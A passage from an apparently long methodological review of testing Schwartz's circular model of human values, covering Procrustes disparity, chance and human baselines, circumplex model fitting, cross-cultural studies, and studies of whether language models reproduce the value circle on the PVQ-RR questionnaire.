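Analysts often judge maps by eye, so their readings can be too generous. Procrustes disparity instead measures the squared distance left between two maps after one has been shifted, rotated, reflected if necessary, and rescaled to fit the other as closely as possible. In the common version, both maps start at the same overall size, and the disparity runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1. There are several other ways to quantify the similarity of two configurations of points. *Congruence* (Abdi, 2022) describes this problem for factor analyses of the same data.

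The same disparity can reflect different amounts of disorder in circles with different numbers of values. Exchanging two neighbours in a regular hexagon gives a disparity of 0.31 from the original, while the same exchange among ten equally spaced values gives 0.07.

The comparison also needs a chance baseline. The fitting step always finds the best rotation and reflection, so even unrelated maps end up partly aligned. The average disparity over all 60 orders of a regular hexagon is 0.69, not 1, and for ten values it is roughly 0.83. A disparity of 0.6 for ten values is lower than the average for shuffled names, but so is the two-block map's disparity of 0.58 from the ideal circle. Repeating the comparison with shuffled names shows how often a random order fits as well.

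The chance baseline shows only whether a match is better than chance. A researcher needs a human-to-human baseline to show that a language model's map is as close to a reference as a human map would be, because two groups of people never produce identical maps. If the model's disparity from the reference is 0.20, it is nearly as close as another group of people when two human samples typically differ by 0.15, but much further away when they differ by 0.02. The human samples should be about as large as the model's, since small samples give noisier maps and higher disparities.

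The result also depends on the reference used for comparison. Comparing the data with an equally spaced circle penalises uneven gaps between values, which Schwartz's theory allows. Using a map from a human survey avoids this, but the map includes any peculiarities of that survey.

### Fitting a circular model

Statistical models test circular order more strictly than maps do. In Browne's model, introduced in the previous section, the noise-free correlation between two values depends only on the angle between them. The program CIRCUM estimates those angles from the data, along with the share of each score's variance that the model explains. *CircE package* (Grassi, 2014) provides similar estimates in R by maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed correlations most probable. Researchers can leave the angles free, which gives a quasi-circumplex, or force them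 to be equally spaced.

A good fit with free angles shows that the values form a circle in some order. In the six-value example with A and B exchanged, the model fits as well as before, with the angles of A and B swapped. To test Schwartz's theory, the researcher has to compare the estimated order with the predicted one and check whether the angles are estimated precisely enough to establish the order of neighbouring values.

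The Personality Project's *Testing Circumplex Structure* supplies code for four related tests that have the same limit. Acton and Revelle found these four best at distinguishing circles from ellipses and from variables bunched on two axes. One measures how even the gaps between variables are, another measures how much their distance from the centre varies, and the other two measure how much the pattern changes as the axes rotate. The gap test sorts the variables by angle first, so swapping their names doesn't change the result. All four tests use two factors, and with uncentred ratings, one factor may reflect how highly each respondent rates items overall.

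Whether a model fits well is partly a matter of judgement. *Expanding the Map of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Aspirations Using Network Analysis* used CircE on people's life goals. The CFI, which is near 1 for a good fit, was 0.937. The RMSEA, which measures misfit and which researchers usually want below about 0.08, was 0.104. The paper suggests that the small sample may explain the high RMSEA and concludes that the results confirm the circular ordering, but the same figures could also be read as a partial failure.

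*Similarity of vocational interest profiles within families* shows that a strict model test and a count of order predictions can give different impressions of the same data. It tested Holland's hexagon on 4,545 people with a cosine model that fixed the positions in advance. The chi-square test, which checks for any departure from the model, clearly rejected it, as such tests often do in large samples. The CFI was 0.924 and the RMSEA 0.084, which the paper describes as satisfactory. In its printed correlations, 63 of the 72 order predictions hold, 8 fail and one is a tie, for an index of 0.76. In one of the failures, the opposite types investigative and enterprising correlate at 0.31, slightly more than the neighbouring types realistic and conventional, which correlate at 0.29.

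Confirmatory factor analysis usually starts from the items. The researcher specifies which items measure each value, estimates the correlations between the values after removing item noise, and can then constrain those correlations to follow a circular pattern. This deals with unequal reliability, but the model can also fit poorly for reasons that have little to do with the circle. An item may measure two values at once, two items may share wording, or neighbouring values may correlate so highly that the model can't separate them. If the researcher then relaxes constraints until the fit is acceptable, the final model is no longer the one the theory predicted.

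Some factor models test how narrow values nest within broader ones, but not their circular order. *A Hierarchical Structure of Basic Human Values* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) used a third-order model of this kind. Values could nest as predicted even if their order within each group were wrong.

According to *A Test of the Quasi-Circumplex Structure of Human Values*, Schwartz's structure seems valid when researchers use MDS, but not when they use CIRCUM or constrained factor analysis. In *An examination of gender imbalance in Scottish adolescents' vocational interests*, Lasselle, Schelfhout and colleagues (2021) found no consensus in the literature on whether to use confirmatory factor analysis or the randomisation test, and reported both. Reporting both seems sensible because the factor analysis fits the sizes of the correlations, while the randomisation test checks only their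 order.

### Two questionnaires, two methods

The choice of method can determine whether a circle appears. Borg, Hermann and colleagues (2019), in *Do the PVQ and the IRVS scales for personal values support Schwartz's value circle...?*, compared two questionnaires that the same people had filled in, the 21-item PVQ and the Individual Reflexive Value Scale (IRVS). Sociologists and criminologists use the IRVS, which comes from a different theory. It draws on the work of Helmut Klages, who described values with three largely separate dimensions: security and convention, creativity and engagement, and hedonism and materialism.

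The data came from a postal survey on crime prevention in Mannheim, Germany, with 3,272 respondents. Experts assigned 33 of the 37 IRVS items to Schwartz's ten values or to two additions, religion and peace of mind. They could not agree on the other four, which Borg and colleagues left out.

The team then analysed both questionnaires with each tradition's usual method: exploratory factor analysis for Klages and MDS for Schwartz. (The factor analysis was technically a principal component analysis, which summarises many items with a few weighted sums.)

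| Analysis | PVQ | IRVS |
|---|---|---|
| Factor analysis | Three components match Klages' dimensions; four match Schwartz's higher-order values | Less stable; religion forms its own component, and four roughly match Schwartz's groups once it is removed |
| MDS of value scores | Circle, stress 0.029 | Circle, stress 0.079 |

With three components, the PVQ therefore supported Klages. Standard rules for choosing the number of components gave four or five, and with four, the hedonism items separated from materialism. But neither solution showed a circle. Factor analysis describes values by their position on a few axes, and an analyst who sorts the items by axis sees separate groups, even when the groups blend into one another around a circle.

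MDS produced nearly the same circle from both questionnaires, including the one designed around Klages' dimensions. Borg and colleagues started from an equally spaced theoretical circle, but random starts led to the same result, so the starting map probably did not create the order. Centring the ratings also made little difference. The stress for the IRVS was 0.079 with centring and 0.069 without.

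They also put the ten PVQ values and the twelve IRVS values on a single map, which had a stress of 0.09. Equivalent values mostly lay close together. The larger gaps were for conformity, tradition and security, which the two questionnaires measure with rather different items. On a map of the IRVS values alone, security was nearer to benevolence and universalism, while PVQ security was nearer to power and achievement. Forcing all 22 points onto a perfect circle, which the theory doesn't require, raised the stress modestly, to 0.14.

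Religion fitted the circle worst. Its position near tradition, conformity and security made sense, but it contributed far more to the stress than any other value. Peace of mind fitted easily. So a researcher could add a value without changing the order of the others, whereas factor analysis tended to give religion a component of its own.

Borg and colleagues also tested individuals with unfolding, which places each respondent on the same map as the values, closer to those they rate as more important. Unlike correlations across the sample, this checks whether one person's ratings are compatible with the circle. The stress, a measure of misfit, was 0.17, and for 97% of respondents the individual contribution to it was within two standard deviations of the average.

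The conclusion that both questionnaires fit the circle better than Klages' dimensions is plausible because the two maps agree closely. But the paper uses permutation tests for the stress and judges the order by reading the maps. It did not check how often shuffled value names would match Schwartz's order as well as the actual ones do. Since the maps are so similar, such a test would probably have favoured the theory, but it might also have shown that the data give little evidence about the sequence within each higher-order group.

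### What a sound test should report

- What varied between the rows of data, and how many separate people, prompts, models or texts there were.
- The items behind each score, the reliability of each score, and whether the researcher centred the ratings.
- The full correlation matrix, so that others can check individual pairs as well as averages by distance.
- The circular order fixed in advance, including how it places tradition and conformity.
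- A measure of order, such as the correspondence index, with its label permutation p-value and the predictions that failed.
- A separate test of the order within the higher-order groups.
- For a map, the stress, the starting arrangements, and whether random starts gave the same order.
- For Procrustes disparity, the reference map, the result for shuffled names, and the disparity between human samples of similar size.
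- For a fitted model, the estimated angles with their uncertainty, and every constraint that the researcher relaxed along the way.

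## How closely do human answers follow the circle?

Averaged over many countries, people's answers follow Schwartz's order almost exactly. Individual samples follow it less closely, and they tend to depart from it in the same ways. Neighbouring values merge, and the contrast between growth and protection values is weaker in less developed countries.

### Maps from 1992 to 2011

The early evidence came from MDS maps of single questionnaire items. Researchers tried to draw boundaries, straight or curved, that separated each value's items from the rest.

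Schwartz began his 1992 chapter with ten separate wedges and later merged the wedges for tradition and conformity. He concluded from his data in 20 countries that the ten values, and most of the items, meant much the same thing in most groups.

*Identifying culture-specifics in the content and structure of values* (Schwartz and Sagiv, 1995) extended the evidence to 88 samples from 40 countries. The ten values and the two opposed pairs of higher-order values appeared widely. Single items were less stable. Of these, 44 had a consistent meaning across cultures, but in the average sample about one item in six fell outside the region of its own value. "Healthy" has appeared beside hedonism, achievement, self-direction and benevolence in different samples.

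Few of these samples represented a whole population, so Bilsky and Janik turned to the European Social Survey. They removed respondents who skipped more than five of the 21 items or gave the same answer to more than 16. This cut Ireland's second-round sample from 2,286 people to 1,139, but every other sample lost less than a fifth.

Germany was a useful case because Mohler, Rammstedt and Wohn had reported in 2006 that German answers showed "quite some deviations from the ideal value circle". Bilsky and Janik mapped three rounds of German data and found every value in its predicted place each time. However, they started the mapping program from Schwartz's circle, so other orders might fit the answers about as well.

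In 2011, Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz published results for 71 national samples from 32 countries. They concluded that the circle "fits somewhat less well in less developed societies".

Bilsky and Janik treated some departures from the circle as minor, especially when two neighbours from the same higher-order group shared a region. That is reasonable if values form a continuum, but it made the maps a weak test of the order within each group. *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations* (Coelho, Hanel and colleagues, 2018) lists typical departures found in earlier Brazilian studies. Stimulation merged with hedonism in one study and with self-direction in another, and universalism and benevolence tended to share a region. More seriously, stimulation and benevolence swapped places in one study.

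Some departures from the circle may reflect real differences between groups. Coelho and colleagues give the example of family doctors, who presumably need to value both achievement and benevolence to succeed. In a sample of doctors, these two opposed values might lie side by side.

### Nineteen values in 49 groups

*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) tested the nineteen-value circle on 53,472 people who had answered one of 32 language versions of the PVQ-RR. Researchers in each country recruited their own samples between 2017 and 2020, mostly by convenience. The samples ranged from 226 people in Romania to 6,867 in the United States.

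Schwartz and Cieciuch centred the ratings, pooled the groups' correlations with equal weight, and mapped the result. All nineteen values appeared in the predicted order. They were unevenly spaced, with values from the same higher-order group slightly clustered, as the theory allows. The two new values, face and humility, filled the large gaps on either side of conservation. Humility did so even though answers to its three items agreed poorly (average reliability 0.47).

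Two values were slightly off the rim. Tradition lay a little outside it, as it usually had with the older questionnaire. Societal security lay a little inside, because it correlated more positively with the universalism values than its position predicts. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest this is because societal security and universalism both involve concern for the wider society.

The predicted order seems to have changed since 1992. In the ten-value list, universalism comes between benevolence and self-direction, and the 2012 version of the theory put humility next to benevolence. Schwartz and Cieciuch list the nineteen values in circular order in their table of definitions and in the key to their map, and both lists put humility next to universalism and benevolence next to self-direction. If their map follows these lists, universalism and benevolence have changed places in the theory as well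 as in the data. The two belong to the same higher-order group, so the broad pattern is unaffected, but a study that uses this map as a reference should specify which order it is testing.

Schwartz and Cieciuch then rotated each group's map to fit the pooled one and compared the two with Tucker's phi. For one axis of the maps, this is

φ = Σxy / √(Σx² Σy²)

where x and y are a value's positions on that axis in the two maps. It is 1 when the positions match up to a change of scale, and researchers usually accept 0.90 or more as a match. The first axis is roughly the contrast between personal and social values, and the second the contrast between growth and protection.

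| | Nineteen values | Ten values |
|---|---|---|
| Average phi, personal–social | 0.964 | 0.968 |
| Average phi, growth–protection | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Groups above 0.90, personal–social | 49 of 49 | 48 of 49 |
| Groups above 0.90, growth–protection | 40 of 49 | 38 of 49 |

With nineteen values, only Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines scored below 0.85 on the second axis, a level that indicates a clear mismatch. With ten values, only the Philippines did not reach 0.90 on both axes.

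### How far apart are two human samples?

These figures give a rough idea of how much human maps vary. If the two axes are weighted equally, an average phi of 0.947 corresponds to a Procrustes disparity of 1 − 0.947², or about 0.10, between a typical group and the pooled map. Two groups usually differ more from each other than from the pooled map. If their departures from it are unrelated, the disparity between them is about 0.20, or slightly less after rotating one map to fit the other.

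A disparity of 0.02 from the pooled map would therefore be unusually low for a human group. Pooling cancels out many of the peculiarities of real groups, so a disparity that low wouldn't mean the answers were especially human.

Part of the variation is sampling error. With 226 respondents, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.07, so two correlations that truly differ by 0.05 will often come out in the wrong order. With 6,867 respondents the standard error is about 0.01.

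In *Structural equivalence of the values domain across cultures*, Fontaine, Poortinga and colleagues (2008) tried to separate sampling error from real differences. They gave the Schwartz Value Survey to a student sample and a teacher sample in each of 38 countries. The theory described the average structure very well. Sampling error explained some but not all of the departures from that average. Student samples fitted the average better than teacher samples did, and Western samples fitted it better than non-Western ones.

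The remaining departures were related to national development. Respondents' answers contrasted growth with protection more strongly in more developed countries. The European Social Survey and the PVQ-RR data show the same pattern. Across the 49 groups, the United Nations' Human Development Index correlated at 0.48 with phi on the growth–protection axis, while sample size made no difference. Because the pattern appears in three questionnaires, it is unlikely to be an accident of one of them.

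Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Strack and Dobewall objected to the word "somewhat" in the 2011 conclusion and argued that the structure in less developed European countries is an ellipse. The very weak growth–protection axis in their Turkish data, described earlier, supports their argument. But an ellipse can still have the values in the right order, so this finding counts more against equal spacing than against Schwartz's claim.

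The cause of the weaker contrast is also uncertain. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that development gives people more freedom to choose goals of growth and self-expression. They also found that their measurement model for achievement and power fitted worse in less developed countries, and suggest that this could lower the match on the second axis. The weaker contrast could therefore partly reflect how well the items work there.

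The choice of questionnaire may matter even more than the country. Schwartz and Cieciuch cite a similar analysis by Fischer (2013) of 53 teacher samples that answered the older survey. Congruence with the overall ten-value map averaged 0.525, compared with 0.953 for the PVQ-RR. Converted in the same way, 0.525 is a disparity of about 0.72, not far below the roughly 0.83 expected when value names are shuffled. This is hard to reconcile with decades of maps that researchers judged to support the theory. The researchers may have been too generous, or Fischer's analysis may differ from the PVQ-RR analysis in more than the questionnaire. Either way, a PVQ-RR benchmark shouldn't be applied to answers from another questionnaire.

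### Can the answers separate neighbouring values?

Until 2004, support for the theory came from researchers judging maps by eye, using samples from more than 60 countries. Schwartz and Boehnke then ran the first formal statistical test, which partly supported the theory, as described earlier. In the French and Swiss study that followed, the main obstacle was that some values correlated too highly to tell apart.

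The short European questionnaire has the same problem. *Bringing Values Back In* (Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz, 2008) tested it on national samples from 20 countries and could distinguish only seven values, so some neighbouring pairs had to be combined. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* notes that comparing countries' averages may not be meaningful even for these seven. Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz, in *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values*, acknowledged that early factor analyses had separated the ten values poorly.

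One reply is that the values are distinct and the items are at fault. Knoppen and Saris (2009), in *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values*, treated the problem as a trade-off, because similar items measure one thing well but a broad value needs varied items.

The PVQ-RR, which measures each of nineteen narrower values with three items, supports this reply. Schwartz and Cieciuch tested whether neighbouring values within each higher-order group were distinct. They grouped humility with self-transcendence, hedonism with openness and face with conservation.

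| Higher-order group | Cultural groups with acceptable fit on all three measures |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 48 of 49 |
| Openness to change | about 88% |
| Conservation | about 84% |
| Self-enhancement | 22 of 49 |

For self-enhancement, the model fit acceptably everywhere after changes such as allowing two similarly worded items to share some error. The items on having ambitions and being successful were one such pair. The third achievement item, on recognition from others, was less similar to either and sometimes also measured dominance.

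*The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that the PVQ-RR measured the nineteen values consistently among 9,590 people in China.

These results answer the complaint that neighbouring values can't be told apart, at least with good items. Schwartz and Cieciuch fitted each higher-order group separately, because opposed values tend to load on each other's factors, which would have obscured whether neighbours were distinct. Because they fitted the groups separately, their results don't answer the complaint about the circular model as a whole, and their evidence for the order of all nineteen values is the map.

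The 49-group map used centring, but the circle can appear without it. Bilsky and Janik found the predicted order in Germany from raw ratings, and centring made little difference in the Mannheim study by Borg and colleagues. However, centring often does affect whether opposed values correlate negatively, as explained earlier.

### Does the circle exist within one person?

Most of the evidence so far concerns differences between people. If the circular model is right, the differences between one person's ratings and the average ratings form a wave around the circle, with a peak on one side and a trough on the other. But a person's ratings also reflect the ranking that most people share, which need not form a wave.

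The 49-group data show this clearly. The table gives the median group average for some neighbouring values, where 0 is a respondent's average rating.

| Value, in circular order | Median centred importance |
|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.08 |
| Power–dominance | −1.40 |
| Power–resources | −1.33 |
| Face | 0.05 |
| Security–personal | 0.28 |
| Security–societal | 0.32 |
| Tradition | −0.72 |
| Conformity–rules | −0.26 |

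The typical profile dips at power and at tradition, with security well above both. Stimulation and interpersonal conformity have almost the same median (−0.11 and −0.16), although they are on opposite sides of the circle. The average ranking alone would therefore be a poor guide to the circular order.

A within-person test needs a method that can handle the shared ranking. Unfolding can place an unpopular value, such as power, far from most people's positions. Coelho and colleagues cite two studies that found the circle within persons. Gollan and Witte (2014) found it in 17 European countries, and Borg, Bardi and Schwartz (2017) found it in countries including the United Kingdom, the United States and Iran, using both the Schwartz Value Survey and the PVQ.

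People who rate opposed values highly seem to contradict the circle. The sociologist Helmut Klages called one such group "active realists". They value duty and security but also self-realisation, and are often the largest group in his surveys. Borg and colleagues reply that the theory concerns a person's priorities relative to their own average. If someone rates everything highly, their centred scores, which subtract that average, will all be close to zero.

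This defends the theory, but it also means that people with flat profiles provide almost no evidence for it, because their answers fit any order of the values equally well. Only respondents with clear priorities can show whether the circle holds within a person.

Correlations between people can't show whether one person's values rise and fall together over time. People who care more than others about pleasure may also care more about excitement, yet someone who has just had an exciting month might want comfort and less excitement. An ordinary survey would show the first pattern, but seeing the second would require repeated answers from the same person.

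### Do people understand the values as a circle?

The circle might come from people's priorities, or from what the value words mean to them. Someone can recognise that wealth and social power are similar without wanting either. The associations people make between words can also differ from how they prioritise the values. Coelho and colleagues point out that people may associate wealth with helpfulness because doctors earn money by saving lives, even if they see the two motives conflict when deciding whether to give money away.

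According to Coelho and colleagues, *Basic human values* (Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio, 2007) found that the more similar in meaning participants judged two values to be, the less those values differed in importance to them. But the correlation was only −0.26, or about 7% of shared variance. This is weak evidence that meaning and priorities have different structures, because two values can be similarly important without being compatible. For example, stimulation and interpersonal conformity conflict, but their medians are nearly equal.

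Coelho and colleagues mapped the judgements of meaning themselves, in seven studies with 1,086 people in Britain and Brazil. Participants didn't rate how important the values were to them. They judged how similar the values were, sorted them into piles or arranged them in space. The first five studies gave these results:

| Task | Participants | Fit to the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Compare 16 items with one another | 109 students | 0.86 |
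| Compare the ten values with one another | 111 in Britain; 69 in Brazil | 0.89; 0.92 |
| Compare 57 items with the ten values | 156 students | 0.80 |
| Compare 57 items with the four higher-order values | 107 people recruited online | 0.68 |
| Place 57 items on the theory's two opposed dimensions | 167 in Britain; 86 in Brazil | 0.73; 0.72 |

The fit is the correlation after a Procrustes rotation, and in every sample it was far better than chance. It mainly tests the higher-order groups. In the first study, for instance, the reference map put all the items of a higher-order group at a single point. Items spread evenly around a perfect circle would score only about 0.90 against that map, so 0.86 is close to the best that could be expected. For the same reason, these figures can't be compared directly with those from the 49 groups.

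The first two studies are the most convincing, because participants only compared pairs of values and Coelho and colleagues worked out the map afterwards. In the next three, participants used categories or dimensions from Schwartz's theory, and in the fifth they had first read a summary of it. Even then, British participants put eight of the 57 items on the wrong side of a dimension, and Brazilian participants put nine on the wrong side. Both groups misplaced inner harmony, meaning in life, privacy and a sense of belonging.

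The order was less exact within the higher-order groups. In the first study, pleasure swapped places with the self-direction items, and security swapped places with tradition and conformity. In the second study, security was next to power. Coelho and colleagues describe this as a small deviation, although the two are neighbours on Schwartz's circle.

People's understanding of the values therefore has roughly the same structure as their priorities, at least at the level of the four higher-order groups. Someone who understood the ten definitions but had no particular priorities could reproduce much of the circle just by judging which values were alike.

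## Do language models reproduce the circle when they fill in a value questionnaire?

Language models that receive only the questionnaire have not reproduced the circle, mainly because their answers hardly differ from one run to the next. When the prompt also describes who should be answering, the correlations move closer to the human pattern, though how close depends on the description and the model. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest evidence, comparing five prompts on six models.

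### Six models and five prompts

The six models were OpenAI's GPT-4 (the first version, GPT-4-0314), Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, and the open models Llama 3.1 from Meta (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 from Google (9 and 27 billion). All date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't describe current models.

Each run put all 57 portraits of the PVQ-RR into a single prompt and asked for only a number from 1 to 6 for each, so one run stands in for one respondent. Rozen and colleagues ran every model 300 times with each prompt at each of two temperatures, 0 and 0.7. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of each word. At 0 the model nearly always picks the most likely word, while at 0.7 it sometimes picks a less likely one.

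| Prompt | What it adds to the instructions |
|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing |
| Value anchor | "Answer as a person that is", followed by a short description of one value |
| Demographic | A random age, gender, occupation and hobby |
| Persona | A character sketch of two or three sentences, which the model wrote itself |
| Names | A title and surname, such as Ms. Lopez or Mr. Kim |

The value anchors come from a different questionnaire, so they don't repeat the portraits. The anchor for conformity to rules, for example, is "obeying all rules and laws". The list has nineteen such descriptions and a twentieth on animal welfare. If the 300 runs were evenly divided, each description was used in 15, and at temperature 0 those 15 would be nearly identical. The value-anchor data are therefore closer to a sample of 20 respondents than 300. The names prompt, however, used 300 different combinations,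 60 from each of five ethnic groups.

### Rankings close to the human one

To rank the values, Rozen and colleagues averaged the scores on the three portraits for each value and centred the scores within each run. They then calculated the rank correlation between this ranking and the one in Schwartz and Cieciuch's data from 49 cultural groups. The correlation was above 0.8 for many combinations of prompt and model, and between 0.75 and 0.85 with the value anchor.

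GPT-4 with the basic prompt was the clearest exception. It ranked conformity to rules first, which people rank 16th, and benevolence–caring 18th, which people rank first. Gemini was also an exception when prompted to answer as named people at temperature 0.7. It ranked benevolence–caring 13th, and the average scores in the paper's appendix give a rank correlation with the human order of only about 0.49.

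The models also shared some differences from people. With the value anchor at temperature 0, four of the six ranked tolerance first, while people ranked it sixth. The models agreed better with people about the bottom of the ranking, where five of the six put power–dominance last.

### Correlations much further from the human ones

To compare value structures, Rozen and colleagues correlated the nineteen values across the 300 runs, drew an MDS map from the correlations, and fitted it to the map for the 49 groups. The table gives the Procrustes disparity, where 0 is a perfect match. Each cell shows the result for temperature 0, then for 0.7.

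| Model | Basic | Names | Demographic | Persona | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.32 / 0.28 | 0.53 / 0.74 | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.23 / 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.71 / 0.57 | 0.42 / 0.75 | 0.39 / 0.28 | 0.11 / 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.18 / 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 / 0.44 | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.29 / 0.22 | 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
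| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 / 0.82 | 0.23 / 0.12 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.39 / 0.32 | 0.10 / 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | none / 0.64 | 0.23 / 0.19 | none / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.25 | 0.16 / 0.17 |
| Range | 0.42–0.92 | 0.12–0.71 | 0.15–0.75 | 0.22–0.58 | 0.10–0.23 |

Gemini's results at temperature 0 show that a good ranking is little evidence of good structure. By the paper's printed averages, its rank correlation with people was slightly higher under the names prompt (about 0.84) than under the value anchor prompt (0.79). But its disparity, which is higher when the structure is worse, was 0.71 under names and 0.11 under the value anchor.

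The paper also gives correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between the value-anchor maps and the human map. These look like the disparities in another form, because the square root of one minus the disparity gives almost exactly that range.

Rozen and colleagues don't report what disparity to expect for shuffled value names or between two human samples, so rough estimates of both are given below to help in reading the table. The first row repeats the earlier estimate from Schwartz and Cieciuch's data, and the others assume nineteen evenly spaced values.

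| Comparison | Approximate disparity |
|---|---|
| A typical cultural group and the pooled human map | 0.10 |
| Four higher-order groups in the right places, with no order inside them | 0.2 |
| Two halves of the circle, with no order inside them | 0.6 |
| Shuffled value names | 0.92 |

With the value anchor, Gemini, Llama 70B and Gemma 9B came about as close to the pooled map as a typical human group does. GPT-4, with disparities of 0.22 and 0.23, did no better than a map that gets only the four higher-order groups right. It may still have reproduced some of the finer order, but the disparity alone can't show that. With the basic prompt, most disparities were above 0.6, and GPT-4's were close to what shuffled names would give.

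A prompt can get a low disparity without naming a value. For Gemma 2 27B at temperature 0.7, the demographic prompt scored 0.15 and the value anchor 0.17. For Gemma 2 9B at the same temperature, the names prompt scored 0.12 and the value anchor 0.11. For GPT-4, the self-written personas and the value anchor both scored 0.22. The paper gives no margins of error, so gaps this small mean little, and the value anchor had no clear advantage in these cases.

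It is unclear why names and demographic details worked for the Gemma models and so much less well for Gemini and Llama 8B. Perhaps these details move a model's answers in too few directions. If a model mostly gives older characters higher scores on conservation and lower scores on openness, its answers will show that opposition clearly but give little information about self-enhancement and self-transcendence. The circle will then flatten, as it did for some national samples in the European Social Survey.

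### Why the basic prompt failed

A correlation can be calculated only from scores that differ, and almost nothing in the basic prompt would make them differ. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) explain in their preprint that half the runs used the male wording of the portraits and half the female wording. Nothing else changed between runs. At temperature 0, a model should return nearly the same 57 numbers each time it gets the same text. If the two wordings produce two sets of answers, the 300 runs amount to two respondents, and every correlation is 1, −1 or undefined, as for Anna and Ben in the invented example.

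This explains one of the gaps in the table. When Gemma 2 27B answered the basic prompt at temperature 0, some values had exactly the same score in every run, so Rozen and colleagues could not calculate their correlations. (The other gap has a different cause: the model's answers to the demographic prompt were not in a usable format.)

Raising the temperature makes a model's answers vary at random. There is no reason for random variation to follow the circle unless early answers influence later ones in the same run. For example, a model that happens to give a portrait of an adventurous person a 5 instead of a 4 might then rate the next such portrait higher too. Disparity fell at the higher temperature in four of the five models with figures at both temperatures, so something like this may have happened in them. In the fifth, Gemma 2 9B, it rose from 0.42 to 0.82.

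According to the preprint, with the basic prompt, the models' answers either hardly varied from run to run or differed between portraits of the same value. Rozen and colleagues concluded that language models cannot be treated as "individuals" with a coherent set of priorities.

The contradictions support that conclusion better than the lack of variation does. A person who gave identical answers 300 times would also produce no correlations, but that wouldn't mean they had no coherent priorities. When the runs barely differ, the test can't provide evidence for or against the circle.

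### One portrait at a time

Putting all 57 portraits in one prompt lets a model adjust its later answers to match its earlier ones. Rozen and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the two Llama models, presenting the portraits one at a time and asking for an answer after each. They left out the commercial models because this method costs more.

| Prompt | Llama 8B, all at once | Llama 8B, one at a time | Llama 70B, all at once | Llama 70B, one at a time |
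|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value anchor | 0.18 / 0.16 | 0.18 / 0.18 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.14 / 0.14 |
| Demographic | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.29 / 0.22 | 0.26 / 0.26 |
| Persona | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| Names | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.61 / 0.37 | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.48 / 0.69 |

The value anchor again had the lowest disparity for both models, so its advantage does not depend on presenting the whole questionnaire at once. The paper found no significant difference between the two methods, but it tested only the rankings for significance, and the disparities sometimes changed a good deal. With the names prompt at temperature 0.7, presenting items one at a time lowered the 8B model's disparity from 0.57 to 0.37 and raised the 70B model's from 0.44 to 0.69. These large changes in opposite directions suggest that the disparity is rather unstable when the prompt doesn't name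 a value.

### Newer models still vary little

Many later studies have given value questionnaires to newer models, usually to compare average scores. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used the 40-item PVQ with Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) put European Social Survey questions, including the 21 Schwartz items, to each model 20 times. Repeating questions this way can show how stable a model's answers are, but not how its values correlate.

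*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the variation directly. The researchers put World Values Survey questions to 106 models in 625 scenarios, with 150,000 queries per model, and converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. Of the 21 models presented as representative, 11 varied less than any national group of people did. The reported dispersion was 0.08 for GPT-4.1 but 0.48 for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from 2026.

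Zhang and colleagues also measured the distance between each model's answers and those of each country. Their measure combines differences in average scores with differences in how the scores vary and correlate. Differences in the averages accounted for about 92% of the squared distance, so the result gives very little information about value structure.

They conclude that the models have an internal value system, but the evidence supports only the narrower claim that a model's answers stay close to an average, which for most models is unlike any country's. A stable average could come from a goal that guides the model's behaviour, or just from a consistent way of completing surveys.

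Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tried to separate these two possibilities in eight open models from the Gemma 3, GPT-OSS, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families. For real requests for advice or conversation, they measured how likely each model was to produce each of five prepared replies. Earlier research with 681 people had established which values the replies expressed. They then ranked the ten values by these probabilities and compared this ranking with the questionnaire rankings.

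| Rankings compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 | 0.74 |
| PVQ-40 and likelihood of replies | 0.31 |
| PVQ-21 and likelihood of replies | 0.28 |

Scores on the two questionnaires matched each other far better than either set matched the replies. People's questionnaire scores, by contrast, predicted which replies they found close to their own thinking.

Song and colleagues suggest that the wording of the portraits reveals which value each one measures, so a model can recognise the value and respond in a socially desirable way. When they rewrote the portraits to make the values less obvious, answers to portraits for the same value became less consistent. This could also affect the circle, because a model that can tell from the wording that two portraits concern related values could give them similar marks without having any priority that connects them.

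The team also found that demographic personas changed the models' questionnaire answers in human-like ways but had no such effect on the likelihood of the replies. A prompt that brings questionnaire correlations closer to the human pattern may therefore change little else about the model.

### Correlations in simulated survey samples

Other studies, which aim to replace or supplement survey respondents with models, come closer to testing structure. They give a model the backgrounds of many different people and compare the simulated sample with a real one. Few of them use Schwartz's values.

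In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) used two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B, to simulate respondents to the 21-item scale in the European Social Survey. Their main measure was the reliability of each value's score (Cronbach's alpha). The table gives the average gap between the simulated and human alphas across the two models and three test conditions.

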